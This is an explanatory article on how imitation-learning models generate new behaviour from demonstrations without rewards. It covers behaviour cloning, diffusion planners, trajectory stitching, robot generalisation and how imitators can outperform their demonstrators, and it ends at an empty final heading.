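# Generating New Behaviour from Demonstrations Without a Reward Signal

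## What does it mean to learn behaviour from demonstrations without a reward?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from recordings of someone who already acts that way. In reinforcement learning, the usual alternative, the system tries something, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts to score higher next time. The simplest form of imitation learning uses no score. A person drives a car or writes a letter, a recorder stores what the person saw and did, and a program fits a statistical model to the record. The model assigns probabilities to actions, so a computer can sample actions from it, including some that are not in the recording.

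People use demonstrations mostly because rewards are hard to write. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which most adults can demonstrate but few could express as a formula. A slightly wrong formula may be worse than none, because an optimiser can exploit a badly designed reward in ways nobody wanted, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues warn in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). They add that trial and error on a physical machine can be costly or dangerous. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), imitation is now a core part of training the large models that control robots, often combined with reinforcement learning.

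### The basic terms

A van has broken down in the middle of a wide one-way street, with room to pass on either side, and a car comes up behind it. At each moment the driver faces a situation (the car's position and speed, and whatever is visible through the windscreen) and takes an action, such as turning the wheel by some angle. A *trajectory* is the sequence of situations and actions, from first sight of the van to the clear road beyond it. A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory, and the driver is the *demonstrator*, though many papers say "expert". A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. A *reward* is a number that measures how good an action was in its situation, such as plus one for every ten metres of progress and minus a thousand for touching the van. A trajectory's *return* is the sum of its rewards.

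The policy alone does not fix the trajectory. For a trajectory τ with situations s₀, s₁, … and actions a₀, a₁, …, the probability is

p(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

where π is the policy and P describes how the world responds. An imitator copies only the π factors. The P factors belong to tyres and tarmac, which is how a small error in copying can carry the car into situations that no recording covers.

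*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest way to do the copying. It treats the recording as a stack of exam questions with answers, the situation being the question and the demonstrator's action the answer, and adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to the recorded answers. The quantity to minimise is the log loss,

L(π) = −average of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs (s, a).

If the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 0.8, that moment adds 0.22 to the total loss before averaging. If the probability was 0.01, it adds 4.6. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that the formula uses neither a reward nor a model of the environment. The recording doesn't contain probabilities. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) point out that an imitator at a crossroads receives only the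 choice "turn right", never "80% right, 20% left". The imitator has to estimate the percentages from many choices in similar situations.

### Why the model needs a distribution and not an average

Suppose that half the recorded drivers pass the van one metre to the left and half pass it one metre to the right. For continuous actions such as steering, the standard method, which *Ratatouille* (2025) describes for a robot that moves among pedestrians, is to predict a single number and minimise its squared distance from what the demonstrator did. Predicting "one metre left" is exactly right for half the drivers and two metres off for the other half, so the mean squared error is 2. The error falls to 1 if the prediction is "straight ahead", which is one metre off for every driver. Minimising the error therefore steers the car into the van.

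Switching to the log loss does not help by itself. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, observe that a policy whose action distribution is a single bell curve also centres on the mean of the separate options. The model must be able to assign high probability to each of two options and low probability to the actions between them.

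An experiment in *ABC* (2022) isolates this failure. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a plane and has to reach either the top left or the bottom right. Behaviour cloning earned at least the demonstrators' average reward when trained on demonstrations towards only one corner (1,000 trajectories for the top left). When trained on both sets together, it earned no meaningful reward, even though every demonstration was good.

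It is less clear how often real data contain situations with several distinct valid actions. Datres and colleagues built a diagnostic for such situations and found few in the standard simulated robot benchmarks, where plain regression stayed competitive. Regression averages the demonstrated actions, which works well when they are similar, such as when all the drivers keep left.

Two further quantities describe such distributions, and two actions are enough to define them. Let a policy pass left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. *Temperature* is a setting, T, that a user applies when drawing actions: raise each probability to the power 1/T, then rescale so that they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the policy goes left 94% of the time, at T = 2 only 67%, and as T approaches zero it always goes left. (With a 50–50 split, temperature has no effect.)

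*KL divergence* measures how far one distribution departs from another. With p for the demonstrators and q for the imitator,

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over actions of p(a) × log [p(a) / q(a)].

If the demonstrators split 0.8 to 0.2 between left and right and the imitator chooses each with probability 0.5, the divergence is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. The order of the two distributions matters. If a fifth of the drivers go right and the imitator never does, the divergence is infinite. If every driver goes left and the imitator goes right 1% of the time, the divergence is only 0.01 nats, even if there is an open manhole on the right. With unlimited data, as Datres and colleagues recall, minimising the log loss is the same as minimising KL(p ‖ q). Behaviour cloning therefore penalises an imitator heavily for leaving out something that demonstrators do, but very little for occasionally doing something they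 never do.

### How models represent behaviour

*Deep Generative Models in Robotics* (Urain, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2024) sorts the models that can represent probability distributions with several peaks into five groups. Of these, autoregressive, diffusion and adversarial models matter most for producing new behaviour.

An autoregressive model breaks a long sequence into a chain of next-step predictions, each of which depends on everything before it. Language models work this way, with a word or a fragment of a word as each step. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) gives the same loss for predicting the next token from the text so far and the next action from the trajectory so far. For the car, an engineer can divide the range of steering angles into bins and have the model give each bin a probability. This loses some precision, but it lets the model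 represent two humps, since the bins for "left" and "right" can both be high while the bins between them stay near zero. Because the model's input includes its own earlier steps, a car that has begun to go left will probably keep going left.

To train a diffusion model, a program adds noise to recorded actions in many small steps, and a network learns to estimate that noise. In use, the network starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until an action remains. *Diffusion-2BC* (Machado and Antonelo, 2026) explains that different starting noise can lead to different valid actions for the same view of the road. On a benchmark that asks for several valid answers to one input, its variant, which adds a regression term during training, had 85% less error than plain regression but only about 10% less than ordinary diffusion, so most of the gain came from modelling a distribution. Ordinary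 diffusion still drove inconsistently through a simulated town with many junctions. A result from Datres and colleagues may partly explain this. They prove that a smooth map from noise to actions cannot cover many well-separated options without either changing very abruptly or producing in-between actions that no demonstrator took, so some sampled actions may still fall between the valid options. *MARS Policy* (2026) finds that flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, can also produce different valid actions because of its random starting point. Diffusion can also generate a whole trajectory at once, whereas an autoregressive model generates it step by step.

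Adversarial models learn from a contest between two networks. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied this approach to imitating behaviour. The current policy acts in the environment and produces situation–action pairs, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these pairs from the demonstrators' pairs. The policy receives a reward for each pair that the discriminator classifies as a demonstrator's, and reinforcement learning improves the policy on that reward. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes, the reward is the logarithm of the discriminator's output. The cycle repeats until the two sets of pairs are hard to tell apart. On simulated physical control tasks, the method beat its competitors by a wide margin, but unlike behaviour cloning, it needs an environment for the policy to act in during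 training. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) attributes the later popularity of diffusion to steadier training and better samples.

### Four arrangements that people describe as learning without a reward

In the strict version of this setting, no stage uses a reward. Someone records behaviour, a model learns to imitate it, and a user samples actions from the model. The data sets in *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions* (2024) contain no reward information, and the paper stresses that this separates its setting from methods that condition on reward.

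*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward under which the demonstrations look like good choices, then trains a policy on that reward, whereas behaviour cloning copies the demonstrator's actions directly. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction and may have no useful response at a junction the demonstrators never visited. An inferred reward might favour roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which applies to any street. However, the demonstrations don't determine a unique reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's, so each method needs an extra rule for choosing among the candidate rewards.

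Generative adversarial imitation learning belongs here too. Ho and Ermon proved that inferring a reward with no restrictions on its form, and then optimising it, yields a policy that produces each situation–action pair exactly as often as the demonstrator does. Their algorithm aims for an approximate match without searching for a fixed reward. It receives no reward from outside the demonstrations, but it still optimises a quantity that a network estimates.

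In some datasets, each recorded trajectory has a score for its outcome, which the programmer uses to decide what the model copies. Gammelli and colleagues describe a simple version, which ranks the trajectories by return and clones only the top few per cent. Other methods weight each action by how much better than average it was, or give the model the score as an additional input. The training step is ordinary behaviour cloning, which is presumably why people classify these methods as imitation, but they depend on a reward that somebody had to measure.

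Finally, a user may supply a goal only after the model is trained. Yang and colleagues write this as drawing trajectories from a distribution proportional to p(τ) × z(τ), where p is the model of demonstrations and z is larger for trajectories that suit the user. If the model passes the van on either side with equal probability and z is nine times larger for passing on the left, the car goes left 90% of the time. If z specifies only the address where the trajectory should end, no one has to score anything during training. But if z is a prediction of the return, someone had to score trajectories to fit it, so the method still depends on outcome labels.

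Even learning strictly without a reward involves some evaluation, because someone has to choose the demonstrators. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis specify in their definition that the demonstrators are "proficient agents". Gammelli and colleagues list "Who is the expert?" among the design decisions, and say that imitation can do without a reward function because it assumes that the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal or at least good. Leaving drunk drivers out of a data set, for example, is a coarse evaluation that judges each driver as a whole. The training objective doesn't include that judgement. It measures resemblance to the demonstrations, whereas the people who deploy the robot measure success at the task. Urain and colleagues count this mismatch among the field's basic difficulties.

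### Three grades of novelty

"New behaviour" can mean very different things. The least novel kind is a variation of a demonstrated behaviour. For example, the recorded drivers left gaps of 0.8 to 1.5 metres beside the van, and the model leaves a gap of 1.13 metres, which is within that range but appears in no recording.

A model goes further when it combines demonstrated parts in a new way. Suppose some recordings show drivers passing vans and others show drivers turning into side streets. If the model passes a van and immediately turns into a side street, it produces a sequence that no driver demonstrated. Yang and colleagues describe a robot equivalent, in which a model that has seen objects picked up, moved sideways and put down could chain these actions into a task that is absent from its data.

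The last grade is an action that every demonstrator would have a negligible probability of taking in that situation, such as steering into the van.

Demonstrators would take many actions that they never took in the recordings. Ho and Ermon note that in a large environment, a finite set of recordings leaves out most situation–action pairs, and a policy that matched the recorded counts perfectly could never produce the missing ones. Nearly all of these pairs are missing because the data set is limited, so their absence is not evidence that the drivers would have refused them. Whether behaviour counts as a combination or as an action no one would take also depends on the size of the parts being combined, since any crash is a combination of wheel movements that some driver has made. The grade also doesn't settle whether the behaviour is good, because an action that no demonstrator would take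 may be a collision or a better manoeuvre than any of the drivers knew.

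## Can a model of demonstrations produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated?

A model of demonstrations can produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated, and in at least one experiment the new behaviour solved a problem on which every recorded action would have failed. Researchers have obtained such behaviour by generating variations of recorded actions, joining parts of different trajectories, and combining learned concepts. However, some models that imitate well cannot join two trajectories that meet, and diffusion policies trained on small data sets seem mostly to replay stored movements.

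### Drawing variations until one works

A robot with a single stored throw for each target fails when something blocks that throw. Jegorova, Doncieux and Hospedales (2018), in *Behavioural Repertoire via Generative Adversarial Policy Networks*, trained a model to supply other throws. They trained it on about 15,000 simulated throws by a Baxter, a research robot with seven-jointed arms. These throws came from an evolutionary search for variety in arm movements and landing points, not from human demonstrations. Fifteen numbers describe each throw: the position and velocity of every joint at release, and the time of release. The model, a generative adversarial network, learned to turn random noise and a desired landing point into fifteen such numbers.

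In the hardest test, an obstacle blocked every stored throw at the target, so replaying them could not have worked. Jegorova and colleagues drew ten throws from the model and simulated them. Three cleared the obstacle and landed in the basket, and the paper shows two of these working on the real robot. This result comes from one arrangement of obstacle and target, though, and ten draws are too few to estimate a success rate well.

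The model's input did not include the obstacle, so the model generated varied ways of reaching the landing point, and a simulator was used to find the ones that worked. If each draw has a 30% chance of success, ten independent draws have a 97% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A mediocre generator is therefore enough if its outputs can be checked before the robot acts. That check is a form of evaluation, even though training used no score for clearing obstacles.

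A simpler way to get variety is to add random noise to the stored throws. Jegorova and colleagues found that a little noise helped, but more soon made the throws inaccurate. The model's variations worked better than the noisy ones, and in 98.4% of its plans the arm avoided hitting the robot itself, although the model had no description of the arm's geometry. The stored throws were still more accurate than the model's. With random patches of floor blocked, the model was much more likely to land at least one throw in ten, but the stored throws were slightly more likely to land nine in ten, which they did only about 10% of the time.

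### Joining parts of different trajectories

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, introduced Diffuser, a diffusion model that generates every timestep of a plan at once. It represents a plan as a table with one column per timestep, and each column holds a situation and an action. To plan a route from a start to a goal, a program does the following:

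1. It fills the table with random noise.
2. It overwrites the first situation with the start and the last with the goal.
3. The network estimates the noise in each column from the columns near it, and the program removes a little of that noise.
4. The program restores the start and the goal, which step 3 has disturbed, and goes back to step 3 until no noise remains.

Consider an L-shaped corridor with A at (0, 0), B at the corner (2, 0) and C at (2, 2). Some recordings run from A to B through (1, 0), and others run from B to C through (2, 1). No recording runs from A to C. A user asks for a plan of five positions that starts at A and ends at C. Leaving out the actions, the table might change like this (the numbers in the first two rows are invented):

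| Stage | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | (0, 0) | (3.1, −0.7) | (−1.2, 2.4) | (0.3, 0.9) | (2, 2) |
| Part-way | (0, 0) | (1.4, −0.2) | (1.3, 0.6) | (1.7, 1.0) | (2, 2) |
| Finished | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |

In the recordings, the position after A is always (1, 0) and the position before C is always (2, 1), so the network moves the second and fourth entries to those positions. B is the only position that ever follows (1, 0) or precedes (2, 1), so the middle entry ends up at B.

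Each step of the finished plan appears in some recording, but no recording contains the whole plan. Whether the network can join recordings this way depends on how much of the table it processes at once. If it processes only neighbouring pairs of positions, every pair in the plan matches one in the recordings. If it processed all five positions together and fitted the recordings perfectly, it would assign the plan zero probability, because nobody went from A to C. Joining therefore needs a model that does not exactly reproduce the distribution of whole trajectories.

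This is why Janner and colleagues let each denoising step use only nearby timesteps. Repeating the step many times spreads the influence of the start and the goal through the rest of the plan. When they trained Diffuser only on straight trajectories, it produced V-shaped ones that turned where two training trajectories crossed.

They also tested Diffuser on standard simulated mazes, where a score of 100 matches a reference expert. It scored between 113.9 and 123.0 with a fixed goal, and between 127.2 and 132.1 when the goal changed in every episode. The best competitor that learned from rewards averaged 47.0 with a fixed goal and 16.9 with changing goals. The user gave Diffuser only a start and a goal, so no reward shaped these plans. However, the mazes come from the public D4RL collection, and Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*,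 found that most of the start–goal pairs in D4RL's maze tests already occur together in the training data. High scores there show that Diffuser plans well over long distances, but they are weak evidence that it can join trajectories.

A block-stacking task gives better evidence of flexibility. Janner and colleagues trained one model, Diffuser, on 10,000 demonstrations generated by a planning program, then used it to stack blocks in a specified order and to rearrange them to match a reference. During sampling, they favoured plans whose final state fitted the request and in which the gripper touched the block during stacking. Diffuser scored 45.6 and 58.9 on the two tasks, where 100 is perfect execution, while both reinforcement-learning baselines scored zero.

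Diffuser has a second mode, in which a separate network predicts the return of a plan and steers sampling towards plans with high predicted returns. In this mode, its average score on simulated running and hopping was 77.5, against 51.9 for behaviour cloning. Since the predictor needs recorded rewards, the gain isn't evidence about imitation alone.

### Where joining fails

An ordinary cloned policy can join trajectories from different demonstrations by accident. Its only input is the current position, so after travelling from A to B it may copy another demonstrator who went from B to C.

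A policy can fail when a user asks it to go from A to C. Many methods train a policy on triples of a position, an action and a goal, where the goal is a place that the same trajectory reached later. In the corridor, position A never occurs with goal C. If other recordings lead from A to a dead end, the policy isn't guaranteed to head for B. More recordings of the same trips don't add the missing pair, and Ghugare and colleagues prove that such pairs can stay missing even with infinite data.

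To test this, they recorded new maze data in which each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region, and then asked for journeys between regions. They tried the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that predicts the next action from the earlier situations and actions and the desired outcome, and RvS, a plain network that sees only the current situation and the goal. Both did poorly. Ten times as much data barely improved the Decision Transformer, and extra layers made no difference.

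A small change to the data did help. For a recording from A to B, the program finds another recording that passes close to B, picks a later point C on it, and adds the example "at A, with goal C, go right". RvS then improved on five of the six maze tasks, and across ten environments the success rate rose by a factor of up to 2.5. A suitable measure of closeness can be hard to find, though. With straight-line distance, for example, two points on opposite sides of a thin wall count as close, and the added example would point the policy at the wall.

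A model's memory of its own past can also prevent it from joining demonstrations. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) built two small tests with a wall between start and goal. In the easier test, a policy could follow the demonstrators' usual behaviour until it reached a place where the data showed the way to the goal. One policy succeeded this way, but the Decision Transformer failed completely, and the paper attributes this to its use of the entire history. In the corridor, a model that uses its full history and arrives at B from A is in a situation that appears in no recording of a trip to C.

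*Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models* (2025) finds the same pattern in models that generate whole trajectories. A transformer that received the start and goal as a global input could not handle new combinations of the two, but a convolutional network that received them only as the fixed ends of the trajectory could. According to the paper, training pushes a network towards reproducing whole recordings when every part of it receives the start and goal.

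Other researchers build the joining into the procedure. *State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners* (2025) joins short recordings into long ones before it trains the planner, and *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) composes several short generated trajectories into one plan. Joining is evidently possible without rewards, but a designer usually has to arrange it through the architecture, the data or the sampling procedure.

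### Composing learned concepts

The parts that a model combines can also be ideas such as "walking" or "to the right of". *Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* (2024) starts with a diffusion model trained on many trajectories, each with a description. A vector of numbers, which the paper calls a concept, represents each description. To teach the model a new concept, a user supplies three to five demonstrations without a description. The program then leaves the network unchanged and searches for the concept vectors that make those demonstrations most probable.

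Once it has these vectors, the program can add them to others. At each denoising step it estimates the noise as

ε̂ = ε(x) + w₁ [ε(x, c₁) − ε(x)] + w₂ [ε(x, c₂) − ε(x)] + …

where x is the partly denoised trajectory, ε(x) is the network's estimate with no concept, and c₁ and c₂ are concepts with weights w₁ and w₂. Each bracket is the change that one concept makes. The paper combined "jumping jacks", which it had learned from a few demonstrations, with the trained concept "walk" to generate a motion that the data did not contain. In such a case the new concept has demonstrations and the combination has none.

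The clearest results come from a task of arranging three shapes on a plane. The training data described one relation at a time, either "right of" or "above". The model then learned new relations, such as "diagonal to", with a mean accuracy of 0.82. Combining a new relation with a trained one gave an accuracy of 0.80. Describing the same combinations in words, with no demonstrations, gave only 0.13, which suggests that the model could produce the combinations but could not find them from a description.

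Performance fell as the new concept moved away from the trained ones. Accuracy for three objects on a circle was 0.44, probably because that arrangement lies far outside the training distribution, as the paper suggests. A model trained on motorways, exits, merges and intersections reached an accuracy of only 0.24 on roundabouts. A real robot arm succeeded at pushing an object across a table 90% of the time. After demonstrations of pushing on top of a book, it succeeded at that new task 55% of the time. With the original pushing concept, it succeeded 15% of the time and often pushed the book instead. The method assumes that new concepts lie within the range of the trained ones, and the paper has no theory of where that range ends.

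### Robots on tasks, objects and places without demonstrations

In small trials, robots trained by imitation alone have shown some transfer to new objects. *EasyMimic* (2026) trained a robot to pick up and place a pink duck, then tested it on a green duck and a pink cube. A version trained only on robot demonstrations succeeded in half of its trials with the green duck and a fifth of those with the cube. Adding videos of people doing the task improved both results. The new colour was evidently easier than the new shape, which requires a different grip.

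Some tests of "unseen tasks" include a demonstration of the task. *RoboDemo* (2026) excluded five tasks from training but gave the robot a human demonstration of each one at test time. Success on these tasks shows that a policy can follow a new demonstration without retraining, but a person has still demonstrated the behaviour.

The most ambitious recent claims concern π0.7, a robot model with about five billion parameters from the US start-up Physical Intelligence. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions. It followed them much better than the company's earlier models did. It also folded a shirt with a type of robot for which the training data contained no folding, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts at controlling that robot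 remotely. Physical Intelligence (2026), in its announcement *π0.7*, describes these results as "the first signs of compositional generalization".

π0.7 does not test imitation alone. Its training step maximises the probability of recorded actions, as behaviour cloning does, but the recordings include failures and runs by earlier models that reinforcement learning had improved. People also labelled recordings with a quality score from one to five, and in use the operator always requests a five. Ai and colleagues trained a version without any of the robots' autonomous runs, and it did worse on every task in that comparison. Those tasks were all in the training data, however, so the comparison doesn't reveal how a version trained only on demonstrations would handle new ones.

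It is also unclear how much of the novelty comes from the robot model. In one of the best-known examples, π0.7 loads a sweet potato into an air fryer. The website Live in the Future reports that the training data contained only two air-fryer episodes, one of a robot pushing the appliance shut and one of a robot putting a plastic bottle inside. But a person coached π0.7 through the task one instruction at a time, and the company then trained a second model on those instructions to issue them automatically. In other tests, an image generator trained on web data supplied pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The next step came from the person or the image generator, and π0.7 generated the movements to carry it out. The resulting behaviour is still new, but the recombination happened partly outside the model of demonstrations.

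### Recombination or memory?

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, argue that a diffusion policy trained on a small data set works like a lookup table, finding the training image most similar to the current camera image and replaying the actions that went with it. They trained a standard diffusion policy to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different position. When they put the cup between those positions, the policy's movement closely matched one of the four nearest demonstrations. A policy that had learned how reaching depends on position would have reached somewhere in between.

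To measure this, they compared each generated movement with its nearest training movement:

S = 1 − d(generated, nearest) / d(nearest, second nearest)

where d is the average distance between matching points. If the generated movement lies 1 cm from the nearest recording, and the nearest two recordings lie 10 cm apart, S is 0.9. A perfect replay scores 1, and a movement halfway between the two recordings scores 0.5. The policy scored close to 1 on familiar cup positions and also with distracting objects in view. When the researchers replaced the image from the fixed camera with a picture of a cat or a dog, it still produced a movement from the training data.

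They then built an explicit lookup table, which matched the diffusion policy on the familiar positions, ran about 300 times faster and used less than a hundredth of the memory. Success in familiar situations therefore cannot show that a policy has learned more than a table could store.

This doesn't contradict the results from Diffuser, since the amounts of data are very different. He et al. note that typical diffusion policies have over 100 million parameters but train on only 50 to 200 demonstrations. In a toy experiment, they trained a large network on points from the outline of a star. It reproduced little besides the training points when given 20 of them, but filled in the whole outline when given 100,000. They expect that larger robot data sets may bring the same change, but they tested their hypothesis only on small ones.

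Replaying short memorized movements can also produce a full trajectory that is in none of the demonstrations. The policy receives a new camera image after each short sequence of actions, so it could replay part of one demonstration and then part of another.

A test can distinguish recombination from memory if replaying a single recording would never pass it. The blocked ball throw is one such test, and so are mazes in which no recording contains both the start and the goal. Ai and colleagues built another by reversing a pattern in the data. Their recordings showed robots putting rubbish in the rubbish bin and dishes in a separate tub, and they asked π0.7 to do the opposite. A policy that ignores the instruction and copies what robots always did in that scene looks competent in an ordinary clearing-up task, but it puts everything in the wrong place in the reversed one. π0.7 did much better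 than its predecessors on the reversed task.

Holding out whole tasks is a stricter test than moving a familiar object. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners*, a 2026 paper, uses five held-out classes of task on one simulated benchmark. It tests two pretrained robot policies with no demonstration of the new task, then again after fine-tuning on a single demonstration. The difference between the two results measures how much a policy still depends on seeing the task done. Some doubt remains for a model with a huge training set, because it is hard to establish that the data contained nothing similar. Ai and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with their own instructions.

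### Why a plausible sample can fail

A sample can closely resemble the training data and still fail, often because the model lacks relevant information. In the obstacle test by Jegorova and colleagues, most of the throws sampled from the model were presumably reasonable throws at the target, but the model received no information about the obstacle.

Joined plans can fail because the parts don't fit together. Suppose the corridor recordings store positions but not speeds. One demonstrator, whose trip ended at B, may have arrived too fast to turn, while another started there from a standstill. Both halves of the joined plan look ordinary, but a real vehicle would overshoot the corner.

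*Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (2026) identifies a mathematical version of the problem in planners that generate overlapping pieces of a plan and nudge them into agreement. A probability distribution over whole plans is like a landscape in which more probable plans lie higher. The corrections during denoising should point uphill, and a walk around a closed loop can't gain height overall. The paper shows that when corrections from separate pieces are combined, some loops generally would gain height, so no landscape fits them. The planner is therefore not sampling from any distribution over whole plans, however good its model of each piece. The paper proposes adding up the scores of all the pieces first and then following the slope of the total, so that a disagreement inside one piece also changes its boundaries with the others.

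Some plausible behaviour fails at the task. In the roundabout test from *Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling*, one of the competing methods rarely crashed but never completed the crossing, because its car typically drove to the centre of the roundabout and got no further. The robot in *EasyMimic* sometimes placed an object so near an edge that it fell off, or knocked over the stack it was building. In each case most of the movement would pass for a demonstrator's, but the outcome depended on a few centimetres or a single turn, which have little effect on a measure of average resemblance.

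## Can an imitator perform better than the people it imitates?

An imitator can outperform every one of its demonstrators, even though it learns their mistakes along with their skills. When the demonstrators make different mistakes, sampling at a low temperature removes many of them, and when they know different things, the imitator can combine their knowledge. Going further, by searching for the most probable behaviour of all or training a model on its own most common answers, can also help up to a point. Beyond that, the output tends to become repetitive, very short or confidently wrong.

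### Why an exact copy cannot beat the best demonstrator

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers several experts who can act in the same situations. For each situation in the data, one expert, chosen uniformly at random, supplies the recorded action. Each action has a reward, but only the evaluator uses it. The imitator "transcends" the experts if its average reward is higher than the best single expert's.

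Suppose the imitator has unlimited data and minimises the log loss perfectly. With k experts whose policies are π₁ to πₖ, it learns their average:

π̂(a | s) = [π₁(a | s) + … + πₖ(a | s)] / k

The expected reward is a sum of rewards weighted by action probabilities, so averaging the policies also averages their rewards:

R(π̂) = [R(π₁) + … + R(πₖ)] / k

An imitator that exactly copies a group of people performs at the group's average, so it cannot do better than the best of them. If three chess players find the best move in 30%, 40% and 50% of positions, an imitator that copies each of them equally often finds it in 40%.

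### How a low temperature acts as a vote

Now suppose three players are equally strong. In some position, each plays the best move with probability 0.4 and otherwise makes one particular mistake, different for each player. In the average policy, the best move has probability 0.4 and each of the three mistakes has probability 0.2. At temperature 1, the imitator plays the best move 40% of the time, as often as each player does. Lowering the temperature raises the probability of the most probable move, which here is the best one.

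If all three players make the same mistake, that mistake has probability 0.6 and the best move still has 0.4. Lowering the temperature then makes the imitator worse:

| Temperature | Chance of the best move, separate mistakes | Chance of the best move, one shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts, though the best move needs only more support than any single alternative. The model also has an advantage over a real committee because its probabilities pool many recorded decisions. If the three players voted once on this position and broke ties at random, they would choose the best move only about half the time.

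They prove that if always taking the most probable action beats the best expert, then so does sampling at any temperature below some threshold. An imitator can even outperform a single demonstrator. If a player usually finds the best move but sometimes moves at random, a model of that player can beat them by choosing the most probable move, because the random moves are spread over many alternatives and none of them becomes the most probable.

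### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on human games from Lichess, a free online chess site. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. It received the moves and the result, but no player ratings, no picture of the board and no rules.

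The three models learned from games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively on the Glicko-2 scale, where stronger players have higher ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap.

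Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. In 100 games by the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than five points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment. Even at the low temperature, the model chose Stockfish's top-ranked move only 30% of the time, up from 23%.

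Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve on its teachers because a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes scattered errors, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who does the same. They measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred often in the data, and found that variety fell as the rating cap rose. The measure mostly covers openings and endgames, because positions in the middle of a game rarely repeat. A small model playing without a board may also be unable to play much above 1500 regardless of its training data, and an experiment with three rating caps can't rule that out.

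At a low temperature, the model plays moves that the demonstrators often play, so each move is ordinary. But perhaps none of the demonstrators would play a whole game without the usual blunders. Zhang and colleagues point out that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

### Pooling what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways an imitator can outperform its demonstrators. *Denoising* removes their scattered errors. *Selection* is possible when demonstrators have different specialities and mostly act within them. *Generalisation* combines the knowledge of several people to handle a case that none of them could.

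Selection can work even at temperature 1. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 10% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 50%. But in the recorded data, the lawyer wrote 90% of the answers to legal questions and the doctor wrote 90% of the answers to medical ones. A model that copies this data exactly is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The proof that an exact copy cannot beat the best expert doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every expert contributes equally in every situation. Abreu and colleagues show that, with two experts, selection works only if the better expert on a question is, on balance, more likely to answer it.

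They tested all three ideas on a network of facts about fictional people, places and things, which could not have appeared in a language model's earlier training data. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs, some of them false, about these facts.

In the denoising test, each expert's chance of knowing a given fact was as low as 20%, and otherwise the expert believed a random falsehood of the same kind, such as the wrong country. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learned from 100 such experts and answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. For a typical fact, about twenty experts agreed on the truth, while the other eighty were split among many wrong answers. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

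For selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the network into 5,000 topics. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts, but wrote more often about familiar topics. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. Accuracy also rose as the experts kept more strictly to what they knew.

Generalisation was much harder. The questions had two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where someone was born, when one expert knows the country and another knows the capital. A larger model, with a billion parameters, had learned the single facts almost perfectly and had also trained on 80,000 two-step facts in which one expert knew both halves. It answered 34% of the questions that crossed between experts correctly, compared with 20% for guessing from which names tend to occur together. Like the planners that could not join two trajectories, it often failed to combine two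 facts it had learned. Varying the wording of the single facts in training raised its accuracy to 37%. Accuracy exceeded 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate answer first, since each step then needed only a fact that some expert had stated.

These experiments show that each route is possible, but the simulated experts were very well suited to showing it. In the denoising test, their errors were independent by design. Real people often share a misconception, and on questions where they do, a model needs data in which the people who know better also write more.

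### Why the most probable sequence can be untypical

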